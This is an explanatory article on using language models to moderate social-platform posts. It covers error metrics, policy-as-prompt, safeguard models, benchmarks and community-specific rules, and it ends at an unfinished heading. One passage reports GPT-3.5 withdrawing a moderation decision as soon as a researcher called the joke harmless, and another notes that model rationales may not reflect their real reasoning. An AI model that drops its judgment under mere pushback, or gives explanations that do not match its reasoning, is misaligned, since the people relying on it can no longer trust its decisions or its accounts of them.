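# Content Moderation by Language Models on Social Platforms: Wrongful Removals, Missed Violations and Changing Norms

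## What moderation by language model is, and the two ways it goes wrong

Moderation by language model means using a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to process and produce language, to judge whether a post or account on a social platform breaks the rules. Language models are the newest tool for content moderation, an older practice. The text of the European Union's Digital Services Act published by the Council of the EU defines content moderation as anything a provider does, by machine or by hand, to detect and deal with material that is illegal or conflicts with its terms. A platform can remove a post, block access to it, cut off the money it earns or suspend the account behind it. It can also demote the post, so that it appears far down people's feeds or not at all, or cover it with a warning label that readers must click through.

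Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), the British communications regulator's overview based on two years of talks with six companies, describes a milder measure than removal. Some services demote "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking a rule without breaking it. Outsiders can sometimes tell that a removal was wrong, but wrongful demotions are much harder for them to identify because companies publish less about demotions.

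The volume is enormous. Platforms in the EU must file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts about 3.8 billion of them over 180 days, 43% from fully automated decisions. (The count includes marketplaces as well as social platforms, and "automated" can mean anything from a word filter upwards.)

The rules the system enforces depend on where the post appears. Platform-wide policies apply to every user, while community rules are set by a group within the platform for itself, such as a subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums. According to Ofcom, Reddit's platform-wide policies take precedence, and reports under them go to both Reddit's employees and the forum's volunteer moderators; reports under a community rule go only to the volunteers. A baking forum might ban photographs without a recipe. Removing such a photograph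 would be correct there but a mistake elsewhere on the site, so anyone who calls a removal an error must first specify which rule they are judging it by.

### From word lists to models that read the policy

The first automated tools looked for exact matches. A keyword filter blocks posts that contain a listed word, and hash-matching reduces a file to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known forbidden files. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) likens these tools to find-and-replace, which minor alterations defeat. For example, "c0vid" gets past a filter for "covid". Platforms still use fingerprints to catch copies of known illegal images.

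A trained classifier instead learns from examples. Annotators label posts according to written guidelines, and training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs resemble those labels. The model never receives the rule itself, only the labels, which include any misreadings and disagreements among the annotators. When the company rewrites the rule, some of the labels become wrong, and Palla and colleagues note that relabeling those posts is often impractical.

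The best-known classifier of this period was Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It took a short text and returned a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* was among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it, and the weaknesses it describes largely apply to other classifiers of the period. Perspective had no information about the speaker, the audience or the conversation, so an insult got the same score whether it came from a friend or a stranger. Jigsaw's own early tests found that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes, so scores from different years are not comparable. The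 service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason.

A language model can moderate content by reading a written rule and applying it. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) described a procedure in which policy staff write a rule and label a small set of examples, and the model then reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the staff's answers. Where the labels differ, staff ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the rule, rewrite it and run the test again. OpenAI estimated that its product cut the time needed for a policy change from months to hours. Independent results from that year were more modest. *Watch Your Language* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 judged toxicity correctly 73% of the time, better than the commercial classifiers,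 and that newer and larger models improved on it only slightly. The study concluded that human review was still necessary. Those models are now several generations old, so the 73% figure is not a guide to current performance.

Palla and colleagues call the arrangement policy-as-prompt: the model receives the written rule when it makes a decision, instead of being trained on labelled examples of that rule. Some developers now train safeguard models for this job. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, reasons over a policy supplied by the developer using it and returns a label with an explanation. In April 2025, *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) described the practice as early and largely experimental. That description is out of date now that Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe deploying more advanced AI for enforcement. Older tools remain in use, and Wisniak expects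 cheap, simple filters to keep handling spam and other easy cases while harder ones go to a language model.

### What a language model adds, and what it leaves undone

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes moderation as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a policy. The prompt contains an instruction, the policy and the post, and can also include the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The model assigns a probability to each permitted answer, in the simplest case "violation" or "no violation", and the platform acts when the probability of "violation" exceeds a threshold it has chosen.

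Because P is only an input, staff can replace the text of the rule and the same model will apply the new one immediately, without new labelling or training. The prompt also has room for the context around a post, so the model can take account of information that Perspective could not receive. It can also write a rationale, which a score between 0 and 1 does not provide, though the rationale may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

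Policy-as-prompt does not guarantee that the model applies a rule as its writers intended. Palla and colleagues explain that a platform has to check this by comparing the model's decisions with labels from people, so labelled examples are still needed for testing even though they are no longer needed for training. They also point out that a prompt lacks the redundancy of a large training set, where thousands of other labels outweigh a bad one. One badly chosen phrase in a prompt can affect every decision. Even switching from paragraphs to bullet points or altering the punctuation can change a model's outputs.

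It is debatable how far better models will fix these problems. OpenAI's remedy for biases left over from training was to keep people in the loop. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, expect cost, bias and weak performance outside English to shrink as models improve, but argue that rules in a prompt still cannot fully control what a model does. That seems right, but rulebooks did not fully control human moderators either. The practical issue for a platform is how often decisions are wrong, and whether they remove too much or too little.

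### The two errors

Over-enforcement, or a false positive, is acting against content or accounts that the rules allow. Under-enforcement, or a false negative, is leaving up content that the rules forbid. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, gives an example of each. In the first, an Instagram post supporting "Pink October", an international breast cancer awareness campaign popular in Brazil, showed photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples. Meta's rules allowed such images for medical and educational purposes, and the post was headed "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese, but a classifier trained to find nudity removed it. In the second, a Polish Facebook post urged transgender people towards suicide by showing a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with text about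 curtains that hang themselves. Meta's automated systems missed it, and the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave it up.

Both mistakes came from systems that failed to connect a picture with the words around it, and a model that reads text and images together ought to do better on each. It will still make errors of both kinds, and a platform can usually trade one for the other by moving its threshold. To see what it is trading takes four measures:

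- Precision is the share of removals that were correct.
- Recall is the share of all violations that the system caught.
- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the system wrongly acted on.
- Prevalence is the share of content views (or of posts, where stated) that involve violations.

Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on the number of wrongful removals, and people often confuse them. Precision is the share of all removals that were correct. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that were wrongly removed, and it has a much larger denominator because acceptable posts vastly outnumber removals.

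### One million posts

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts in a day and 5,000 of them break its rules, a prevalence of 0.5% by posts. Its system removes 4,500 of these, along with 500 permitted posts. Recall is 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%. Precision is also 90%, because 4,500 of the system's 5,000 removals were correct.

If the system catches the same 4,500 violations but wrongly removes 1% of the 995,000 permitted posts, it makes 9,950 wrongful removals. Fewer than a third of its 14,450 removals are then correct.

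| | 500 wrongful removals | 9,950 wrongful removals | No moderation at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0 |
| Violations missed | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 1% | 0% |
| Precision | 90% | 31% | none (no removals) |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The general relation, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence by posts *p*, is:

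precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. To keep precision at 90% in the example, the system can be wrong about only one in roughly 2,000 permitted posts. If just 1,000 of the million posts broke the rules, the limit would be about one in 10,000.

Violations are rare on real platforms. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. These figures measure what people saw despite moderation, so violations may well make up a larger share of incoming posts, but they would still be rare after any plausible correction.

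The formula also explains how a system can look excellent in a test and perform poorly in service. If half the posts in a test set are violations, the system with the 1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 99%, but only because the mix of posts has changed. Perspective had a related flaw. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a balance that no real comment section has.

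Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is the worst of these measures. In the last row of the table, a platform that removes nothing and leaves up all 5,000 violations scores 99.5%, higher than the system that caught nine-tenths of them but wrongly removed 9,950 posts. This is because nearly every post is permitted, and leaving a permitted post up counts as a correct decision. Wisniak reports a further objection, that accuracy combines easy and difficult cases. Dividing the mistakes by all content is no better. Meta reported that in one quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of what people posted on Facebook and Instagram, yet the precision it gives for Facebook in mid-2026 is around 91%, which means about nine in every hundred removals were wrong. Meta's *Precision* (2025) warns that at this scale a small drop in precision can mean a large number of mistaken removals.

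None of these ratios accounts for how many people saw a post, so platforms measure prevalence by views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a study from Pinterest, defines prevalence as the fraction of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. Suppose the million posts collect 100 million views in total, and each of the 500 missed violations gets 100. Leaving aside views of the other violations before their removal, prevalence is 0.05%. If one of those 500 goes viral and takes a million of the views, prevalence rises to just over 1%, about twenty times as much, while recall stays at 90%. Prevalence also reflects delays in moderation, since Facebook (2019) included the views that a post gathers before anyone detects it and while it waits for review. Companies used to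 advertise the share of removed content that their own systems found before a user reported it, which measures neither views nor delay. For hate speech on Facebook that share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) conceded that it did not indicate what the company was missing.

These numbers all describe one day's posts under one version of the rules. Policy drift is the gap that develops over time between what a system enforces and what the rules or the community now mean. It can lead to wrongful removals, because a system may keep removing posts that a revised rule allows. It can also lead to missed violations, such as a threat written in slang that came into use after the system's developers last tested it.

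## How a model applies a written rule to a post

Precision and recall are calculated from many individual decisions. Any of these can go wrong while the platform's software is assembling the prompt, before the model processes it.

### From post to label

Whoever sets up the model has to decide how much of the conversation to show it. Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, gave models a Reddit comment, the one comment before it and the subreddit's rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X, and supplied each post's text and images but not the thread around it. They acknowledge that leaving out the thread makes a label like "rude" harder to apply, because a reply can be rude or harmless depending on what it answers. Their models also did not open links, so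 a post with harmless text and a link to a forbidden page looked harmless.

The rules come next, and they can be long. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's. When they gave models only Bluesky's labels and a short description of each, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did, probably because a model given little more than the word "rude" has to rely on what rudeness meant in its training data. Adding the detailed rules, which set out how far each label reaches and what it exempts, roughly halved the flagging. It also raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are, by up to 25%. Palla and colleagues likewise found that accuracy rose as they added facts and examples to a policy, but that the wordiest of several versions with the same content did worst.

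The prompt can be simple. Zhan and colleagues told the model that it was moderating a named subreddit, gave it the comment, the context and the rules, and asked for "True" or "False". Mozilla.ai's documentation describes prompting OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard by putting the policy in the system message, the instructions that come before the content, and asking for a reply that ends in VIOLATION or SAFE. The software that acts on the reply needs this fixed ending because it cannot interpret a paragraph of argument.

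Some systems need a number as well as a label. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives every candidate token a raw score before choosing. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small moderation model that answers a yes-or-no question about a post, such as whether it promotes violence. From the raw scores *y* for "yes" and *n* for "no", the software computes

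*s* = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*))

and treats the post as a violation if *s* is above 0.5. With raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", *s* is about 0.73. That does not mean that 73% of such posts break the rule. Whether they do is a matter of calibration, which someone has to check against human labels.

Some models return a reason with the label. OpenAI intends gpt-oss-safeguard's raw reasoning for developers and safety staff, according to its model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, so a platform that wants to explain a removal to the post's author needs a separate explanation. After the model labels a post, the platform decides whether to remove it, send it to a person or do nothing.

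### One post, and one changed clause

Take an invented forum for the residents of a town. Its moderators have a rule about insults, and their software sends the model this prompt:

> You are checking posts on a town's discussion forum. Apply the rule below. Give a one-sentence reason, then answer VIOLATION or SAFE.
>
> Rule: Do not insult other members. Insults against public figures are allowed.
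>
> Context: Pete, a member, has written that the mayor's new bus fares are fair.
>
> Post: "The mayor is a clown."

A correct reply would identify the insult's target as the mayor, a public figure, and end with SAFE. The moderators then get tired of the tone and change the last word of the rule, so that it reads "Insults against public figures are forbidden." Here is how the model should label five posts under each version.

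| Post | Public figures exempt | Public figures protected |
|---|---|---|
| "The mayor is a clown." | Safe | Violation |
| "You're a clown, Pete." | Violation | Violation |
| "The new fares are a joke." | Safe | Safe |
| "Only a clown would call that fair." (replying to Pete) | Violation | Violation |
| "You're a clown." (replying to the mayor, who has an account) | Unclear | Violation |

The verdict clearly changes only for the first post. "Only a clown would call that fair" insults Pete if the prompt includes Pete's comment, and nobody in particular if it does not. The original rule does not settle the last post, because the mayor is both a member and a public figure and the moderators never decided which counts for more. Two careful people, or two models, could disagree about it.

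A model that ignores the written rule and treats every "clown" as a violation would still get all five posts right under the new rule, so it would get full marks on a test that used only that rule. Under the old rule, its only clear mistake would be the first post.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with images rather than written posts. It pairs each image with several policies, so a photograph containing nudity might be acceptable under a policy for medical education and forbidden under one for a family service. Three models voted on facts about each image, such as whether it showed a medical setting, and software then applied each policy to those facts to determine the right answer. A model earns credit for a pair of policies only if it judges the same image correctly under both the one that permits it and the one that blocks it.

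GPT-5.4 scored only 45.5 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both answers in a pair right at most a quarter of the time, so these models were clearly responding to the policy, but they still failed about half of the pairs. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained specifically for safety classification, scored 1.6. A score that far below coin-tossing suggests it gave nearly the same answer whatever the policy. Ordinary scores don't always show this problem. GuardReasoner-VL-3B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (59.2 compared with 57.8) but a paired score of only 3.2.

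Training on such pairs raised one model's paired score from 4.8 to 72.1. Song and colleagues took a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and penalised it whenever its "violation" score for an image was not sufficiently higher under the blocking policy than under the permitting policy. Written reasoning helped less. One model without this training rose from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned before answering, and *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reports a gain of 3–4% from reasoning on custom text policies. The exact scores will date, as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash already have successors, and text may be easier than images. To find out whether a model follows a rule, testers will probably still have to change the rule and see whether the model's answers change.

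### Where each design keeps the rule

Moderation systems differ mainly in whether the rule is in the prompt, where anyone with access can edit it, or in the model's weights, where nobody can edit it directly.

| Design | Where the rule sits | Work when the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| General model with the rule in its prompt | Prompt | Edit the text, relabel the test posts it affects, test again |
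| Safeguard model built to accept any policy | Prompt | The same |
| Safeguard model trained on fixed categories | Mostly weights | Try a new prompt, and retrain if it has too little effect |
| Small model trained on a community's past decisions | Mostly weights | Collect decisions made under the new rule, then retrain |
| Model trained to derive rules from similar cases | Labelled cases and weights | Fine-tune lightly for a moderate change, retrain or rebuild the rules for a drastic one |

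General models did well in the Bluesky test. On 1,000 posts drawn at random, Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its prompt, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. Bluesky's own system, a mixture of automated tools and human moderators, made no wrongful removals there but had a recall of only 0.12. These figures are shaky, since only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations, by the judgment of Majumdar and colleagues themselves rather than of professional moderators. A second set gives firmer ground. It held 1,000 posts that resembled ones Bluesky had acted on but that Bluesky had left alone, and the annotators judged 346 of them to be violations. Gemini 3.5 caught 87% of those, with a precision of 0.80. (It did about as well with past decisions in the prompt instead of the detailed rules, at a higher cost.)

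The first safeguard models had a narrower purpose. Meta built its first Llama Guard, from 2023, to screen what people type into chatbots and what chatbots answer. It took a list of safety categories as input and labelled text "safe" or "unsafe". Later versions still seem to be specialised for that task. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model from which Meta made it scored 0.44. Training for safety had made it worse at moderating, and supplying the right policy recovered only part of the loss. With its own categories, it also flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations such as newspapers and universities, none of which the annotators thought broke a rule.

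In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that accepts any written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it grew out of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments about whether content broke a given policy. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard beat the much larger GPT-5 at applying several policies at once, in a test that counted an answer only if it was right under all of them. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that running the model on everything a platform publishes would be slow and expensive. The model handles only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), so it is unsuitable for a forum where most posts are memes. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies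 for the model in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, so a small company can now start from those instead of writing its own.

Other developers have since tried to get the same flexibility from smaller models. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 9 billion parameters on policies that contradict one another, so that memorising any one of them would produce wrong answers under the rest. Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters, was trained on 54 million examples, many of which pair one text with two similar questions that have different answers. For instance, a text about burning down someone's house appears with a question about physical violence, for which the answer is yes, and a question about a neighbouring category, for which it is no. In its developers' test of unfamiliar categories, Shieldstral scored an F1 of 0.913. On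 the random Bluesky posts, its F1 was 0.13, and it flagged 34% of them although fewer than 3% were violations. One likely reason is that Shieldstral was trained on short, single questions, whereas Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's entire policy. A platform that wanted to use it would probably do better to split its rulebook into separate questions. A developer's claim that a model adapts to any policy needs checking on the platform's own policy.

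Zhan and colleagues took the opposite approach and used past decisions to teach models the rules. They fine-tuned a separate small model for each of 15 subreddits by continuing its training on 8,000 comments from that subreddit, half of which moderators had removed. The best of these models agreed with the moderators 78% of the time on average, against 66% for GPT-4o with the rules in its prompt. These models caught more violations than GPT-4o but also removed more permitted comments. The comments date from 2016 and 2017 and the models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of which approach would work better today, but the errors show how training on past decisions affects a model.

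On r/changemyview, people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. A member who has been persuaded awards a "delta" to the person responsible. The small models removed several comments that contained little more than the word "delta" or its symbol. These removals counted as mistakes because the moderators had left the comments up. But the moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data, and the subreddit has a rule against misusing deltas, so Zhan and colleagues concluded that the removals were correct. The models had followed the moderators' practice more closely than the moderators themselves did. The small models also removed the comment "Very succinctly stated", which all three large models left up.

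If r/changemyview changed its rule on deltas, this design would adapt slowly. The prompt included the rules, so editing them might have some effect, but thousands of training examples would still bias the model towards the old practice. The moderators would have to enforce the new rule by hand until they had enough decisions to train on.

In *CHAIRO*, Mou and Wu (2026) try to infer a written rule from past decisions. Their software finds labelled posts similar to a given one, and a language model writes a rule based on what they have in common. A second round of training then teaches the moderating model to write a rule, a comparable case and its reasoning before giving a label. One of their examples is the claim that, by exam standards, discriminating against people with low scores is not discrimination. A model reasoning without such a rule found no insult or incitement and labelled the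 claim safe. CHAIRO compared it with "low score equals low ability", produced a rule about indirect discrimination against a group, and labelled it unsafe.

CHAIRO's average F1 was 89.2, against 83.9 for the same kind of training without explicit rules, so the rules seem to add about five points. But the model writes these rules, not the policy staff, and it writes a new one for each post, so a moderator who disagrees with a rule has no single text to correct. Mou and Wu expect light fine-tuning on recent cases to be enough when standards shift moderately, but they base this on results from a different dataset and did not test an actual rule change.

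### Same rule, different decisions

Rewording the policy in a prompt can change a model's decisions even when the policy's meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 requests that users had typed into a music service's playlist generator. They asked GPT-4o-mini to sort the requests into categories such as hate and self-harm, using differently worded versions of the same policy. The model was right 78.90% of the time with a version that changed the punctuation and 78.97% with a more concise version, a difference well within chance. Yet it classified some requests differently under the two versions. A team that looked only at accuracy would miss these changes, but some users would find that requests the service had accepted the day before now broke its rules.

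Newer models seem more consistent. In the Bluesky test, 95–96% of a model's answers stayed the same when the amount of policy text in the prompt varied. Everyday traffic might produce even fewer changes, since three-quarters of the test posts came from sets chosen for a purpose rather than at random.

A model update can also make moderation more lenient even if the prompt stays the same. Zhan and colleagues ran the same test on the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. Recall fell from 56% to 45%, and the August version missed 2,166 comments that the May version had correctly flagged.

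A platform's rule is also one of several instructions that a commercial model receives. Neumann and Turk call this arrangement a prompt stack. The company that developed the model sets instructions at the top, the business using the model adds its own below them, and the developer's instructions should take precedence if the two conflict. In the town forum, any developer instruction about abusive language ranks above the sentence that allows insults against the mayor. The moderators cannot see the developer's instructions and may not learn of a conflict until the model flags a post that they meant to permit. Neumann and Turk do not measure how often this happens. The problem is most likely with permissive rules, since a developer has more reason to forbid abuse than to require it.

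Even if the wording, the version and the ranking of instructions were all settled, the choice of model would still matter. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez and colleagues showed that classifiers of about equal accuracy can label the same post differently because of trivial choices in training, such as the random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices). Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A person's post can therefore be removed because of a training choice unrelated to the post or the rule.

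Models that receive the whole policy can also have equal F1 scores and still disagree about individual posts. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 had the same F1 score as each other on the random Bluesky posts (0.52) and on posts that Bluesky had already acted on (0.92). On the second set, the agreement between their labels was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When prompted to cite the parts of the policy that supported their labels, they cited much the same rules when they agreed and noticeably different ones when they disagreed. For instance, when Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. These citations may be justifications after the fact rather than the reasons for the labels.

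Some of the arbitrariness comes from the rule itself, which can reasonably be read in more than one way. Majumdar and colleagues had two people review the models' disagreements and say which model had decided better, and the two people agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. On posts that one model labeled rude and the other safe, they preferred the same decision just 40% of the time. In the town forum, the moderators would still have to decide whether the mayor counts as a member, even with a better model.

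### Whether a prompt can govern a community

Neumann and Turk think that even stable answers would not let prompts alone govern a community, because volunteer moderators do much more than match posts to rules. They argue about borderline cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as the community changes, and they learn what to revise by handling posts. If a model takes over that work, the moderators lose touch with the cases that would have shown them a rule was failing. They may start to phrase rules to suit the model, which would make the community's norms depend on what the current model can process. Some will keep the prompt secret so that members can't exploit its wording. A model also cannot take responsibility for a decision. Neumann and Turk would therefore let models assist moderators but not replace them.

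A common argument for editable rules is that they adapt faster than anything that needs retraining. OpenAI says that Safety Reasoner lets it change policies in a running product faster than it could retrain a classifier, and that it often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the real risks. This speed is very useful for a forum dealing with a sudden wave of harassment. Neumann and Turk accept that speed is the attraction, but point out that people still have to draft and test the new wording before anyone should rely on it. That is true, but retraining a classifier also requires drafting and testing, as well as collecting examples.

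Volunteers can read a prompt, argue about it and change it, which nobody can do with the weights of a classifier that a company trained. This answers the complaint about who decides better than speed does. A public prompt gives a community more control than such a classifier, but probably less than a group of moderators who know the regulars. The loss also depends on the platform. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that large platforms mostly do not let their frontline reviewers use discretion, so a model displaces less deliberation there than on a forum that its members run.

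Editing a rule gives a community control, however, only if the model's decisions change with the text, and the paired tests on images give reason to doubt that they reliably will. Before putting an edited rule into use, a community can run a few dozen posts that lie close to the changed clause through both versions and check whether the right decisions change. Palla and colleagues also recommend logging every change to a prompt and the reason for it, much as programmers do with code. Moderators who notice a sudden run of odd removals could then at least find out whether someone had changed the wording.

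## Rules that differ from one community to the next

A model that moderates a whole platform has a harder job than one that moderates a single forum, because the same words can be welcome in one group and forbidden in the next. On r/RoastMe, people post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to mock them, so a rude remark about someone's nose is welcome there but would break a civility rule in most other subreddits. Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) give this example in *PluRule* and also note that most subreddits treat self-promotion as spam, while forums for showing off creative work may require it.

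Communities also differ in which subjects they allow. Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the moderators of r/opensource, a forum about software whose code anyone may use and change, ban AI projects. A post announcing such a project would be on topic in a forum about AI.

The r/opensource community has written its rule down, but not every norm is written. Reddit's content policy describes a community's culture as partly explicit, in the rules that moderators enforce, and partly implicit, in how members vote and what they discuss. A regular learns the implicit part by reading the forum for a few weeks. Under policy-as-prompt, a model typically gets only the forum's name, a short description and the list of rules.

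### Early results with GPT-3.5

*Watch Your Language* tested GPT-3.5 on comments from 95 subreddits, giving it each subreddit's description and rules and asking whether it would remove the comments. Moderators had removed half of them. In the median subreddit, the model was right 64% of the time, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 40%. Accuracy varied widely between subreddits. It was 82% on r/movies but 38%, worse than chance, on r/askscience, where members expect expert answers.

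Missed violations made up 87% of all GPT-3.5's mistakes. An adult forum for sexual images was an exception. Wrongful removals made up 68% of the errors there, often because the model flagged the sexual content that the forum exists to share. GPT-3.5 tended to be too lenient in communities stricter than the internet at large and was too strict in this more permissive one, as one would expect if it mostly applied a general standard regardless of the prompt.

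*LLM-Mod* (2024) describes a smaller test of the same model, GPT-3.5, on 744 posts. The model left 92% of the permitted posts alone but caught only 43% of the 144 violations. Only 36 of the violations were real posts. The researchers wrote 47 and had ChatGPT draft the other 61. The model did about equally badly on all three kinds.

The forum r/AskHistorians bans hypothetical questions, and GPT-3.5 could spot one that followed the usual "what if" pattern. It missed a violation on r/changemyview that no single word would reveal. People there must defend an opinion they hold themselves, but the model approved a post headed "Running is the best form of exercise" whose author went on to explain that this was a friend's opinion and that weight-lifting had worked better. The model was also easily persuaded to change its decision. It flagged a pun about sexual orientation on r/Jokes, then withdrew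 its objection when a researcher playing the moderator replied that the joke was harmless.

### PluRule: 1,989 communities in one test

PluRule tests a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, on the same problem. Reddit's moderators sometimes reply publicly to a comment to explain which rule it broke. Kachwala and colleagues took about nine million moderator comments from a Reddit archive and used software to compare the wording of each with the rules of its subreddit. They discarded any that matched two rules about equally well, and used a language model to check that the moderator was enforcing the rule and not just discussing it. This left 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules in 1,989 communities and nine languages. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 by hand, and the software had chosen the same rule as they did in 96 cases.

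The researchers paired each violation with a comment from the same discussion that moderators had not acted on. They chose comments that shared as much of the thread as possible and, among those, preferred ones with few votes, so a model can't succeed just by noticing that a topic is heated or a comment is unpopular. The model judges the two comments separately. For each one, it gets the subreddit's description and all its rules, and must choose either the rule that the comment breaks or "No rules broken". It gets no credit for naming the wrong rule. Half the comments are permitted, so always answering "No rules broken" would be right 50% of the time.

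GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, reached 58%. The table shows how it did as the researchers added more context to the prompt.

| What GPT-5.2 received besides the rules | Accuracy | Violations matched to the right rule | Permitted comments left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comment only | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| Also the earlier comments in the thread | 56.2% | 42.8% | 69.7% |
| Also the post that began the discussion | 57.3% | 42.2% | 72.4% |
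| Also labels showing who wrote what | 57.7% | 43.3% | 72.1% |
| Also the post's images | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| (Always answering "No rules broken") | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

Kachwala and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than the trivial answer. That is true of the accuracy but a little harsh, because the trivial answer amounts to having no moderators. When they counted each violation twice as heavily as a permitted comment, GPT-5.2's score fell to 53% and the trivial answer's to 33%.

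Requiring the model to name the exact rule also makes it look less accurate than it would be in practice. In a thread on r/santamonica about a hotel redevelopment, one member accused another of working for the man behind the hotel and then insulted that man. The moderators applied their rule against calling people paid shills, while GPT-5.2 picked the rule about respecting other members. The model would still have removed the comment, but users would have been given the wrong reason.

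The last column of the table is more worrying, because it shows that GPT-5.2 flagged 27% of the permitted comments as violations even with everything in its prompt. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that moderators remove about 5% of Reddit comments. At that prevalence, a false-positive rate of 27% would hold precision to about 16% even if the model caught every violation. Ordinary comments are probably easier to clear than PluRule's, which all come from discussions where somebody broke a rule, and moderators may have missed violations among the "permitted" comments. But to reach 90% precision with 43% recall, the model could wrongly flag only about one permitted comment in 400, compared with more than one in four now.

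### Which rules are easier

GPT-5.2's accuracy was 69% on pairs involving a civility rule and 63% on those involving self-promotion. It was 47% for rules that demand evidence, 44% for relevance, 43% for effort and 30% for rules about location. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models have learned universal standards in training and have trouble with local ones. Civility and self-promotion are the two most common kinds of rule, which fits this conclusion. Across all 27 kinds, however, the link between how common a rule was and how well a model enforced it was weak, and was statistically significant for only one of the models they examined this way.

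Some of the failures probably occurred because the model lacked the facts. Whether a comment is a repost depends on what other people have already posted, and GPT-5.2 scored 44% on such rules. *LLM-Mod* had earlier reported the same problem with an r/OutOfTheLoop rule against repeating recent questions, which GPT-3.5 could not check. A better model would not help there, but a search of the forum might. With rules against "low effort" comments, the model may have all the relevant facts but not know how much effort the particular community expects.

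Larger models did only slightly better. Across three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, accuracy with full context rose from 48% at 4 billion parameters to 52% at 30 billion. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no significant difference, and the Qwen versions trained to reason before answering did worse than the ordinary ones. The thread, post, names and images together added less than three points to GPT-5.2's score, a surprisingly small gain given how much human moderators rely on the thread.

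PluRule pairs comments from 2005 to early 2023 with the rules that subreddits displayed in November 2025, so the model sometimes had to apply wording that did not exist when the moderator acted. Moderators often remove the worst comments without a public explanation, and PluRule does not include those comments, so it leans towards milder cases, which are presumably harder to judge.

GPT-5.2 also has successors by now, and they may well do better. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) have since tested two other models on PluRule. Both are of an unusual type that picks from a list of answers and writes no text, so their results don't show how the latest general models would score.

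### What regulars know and the rules leave out

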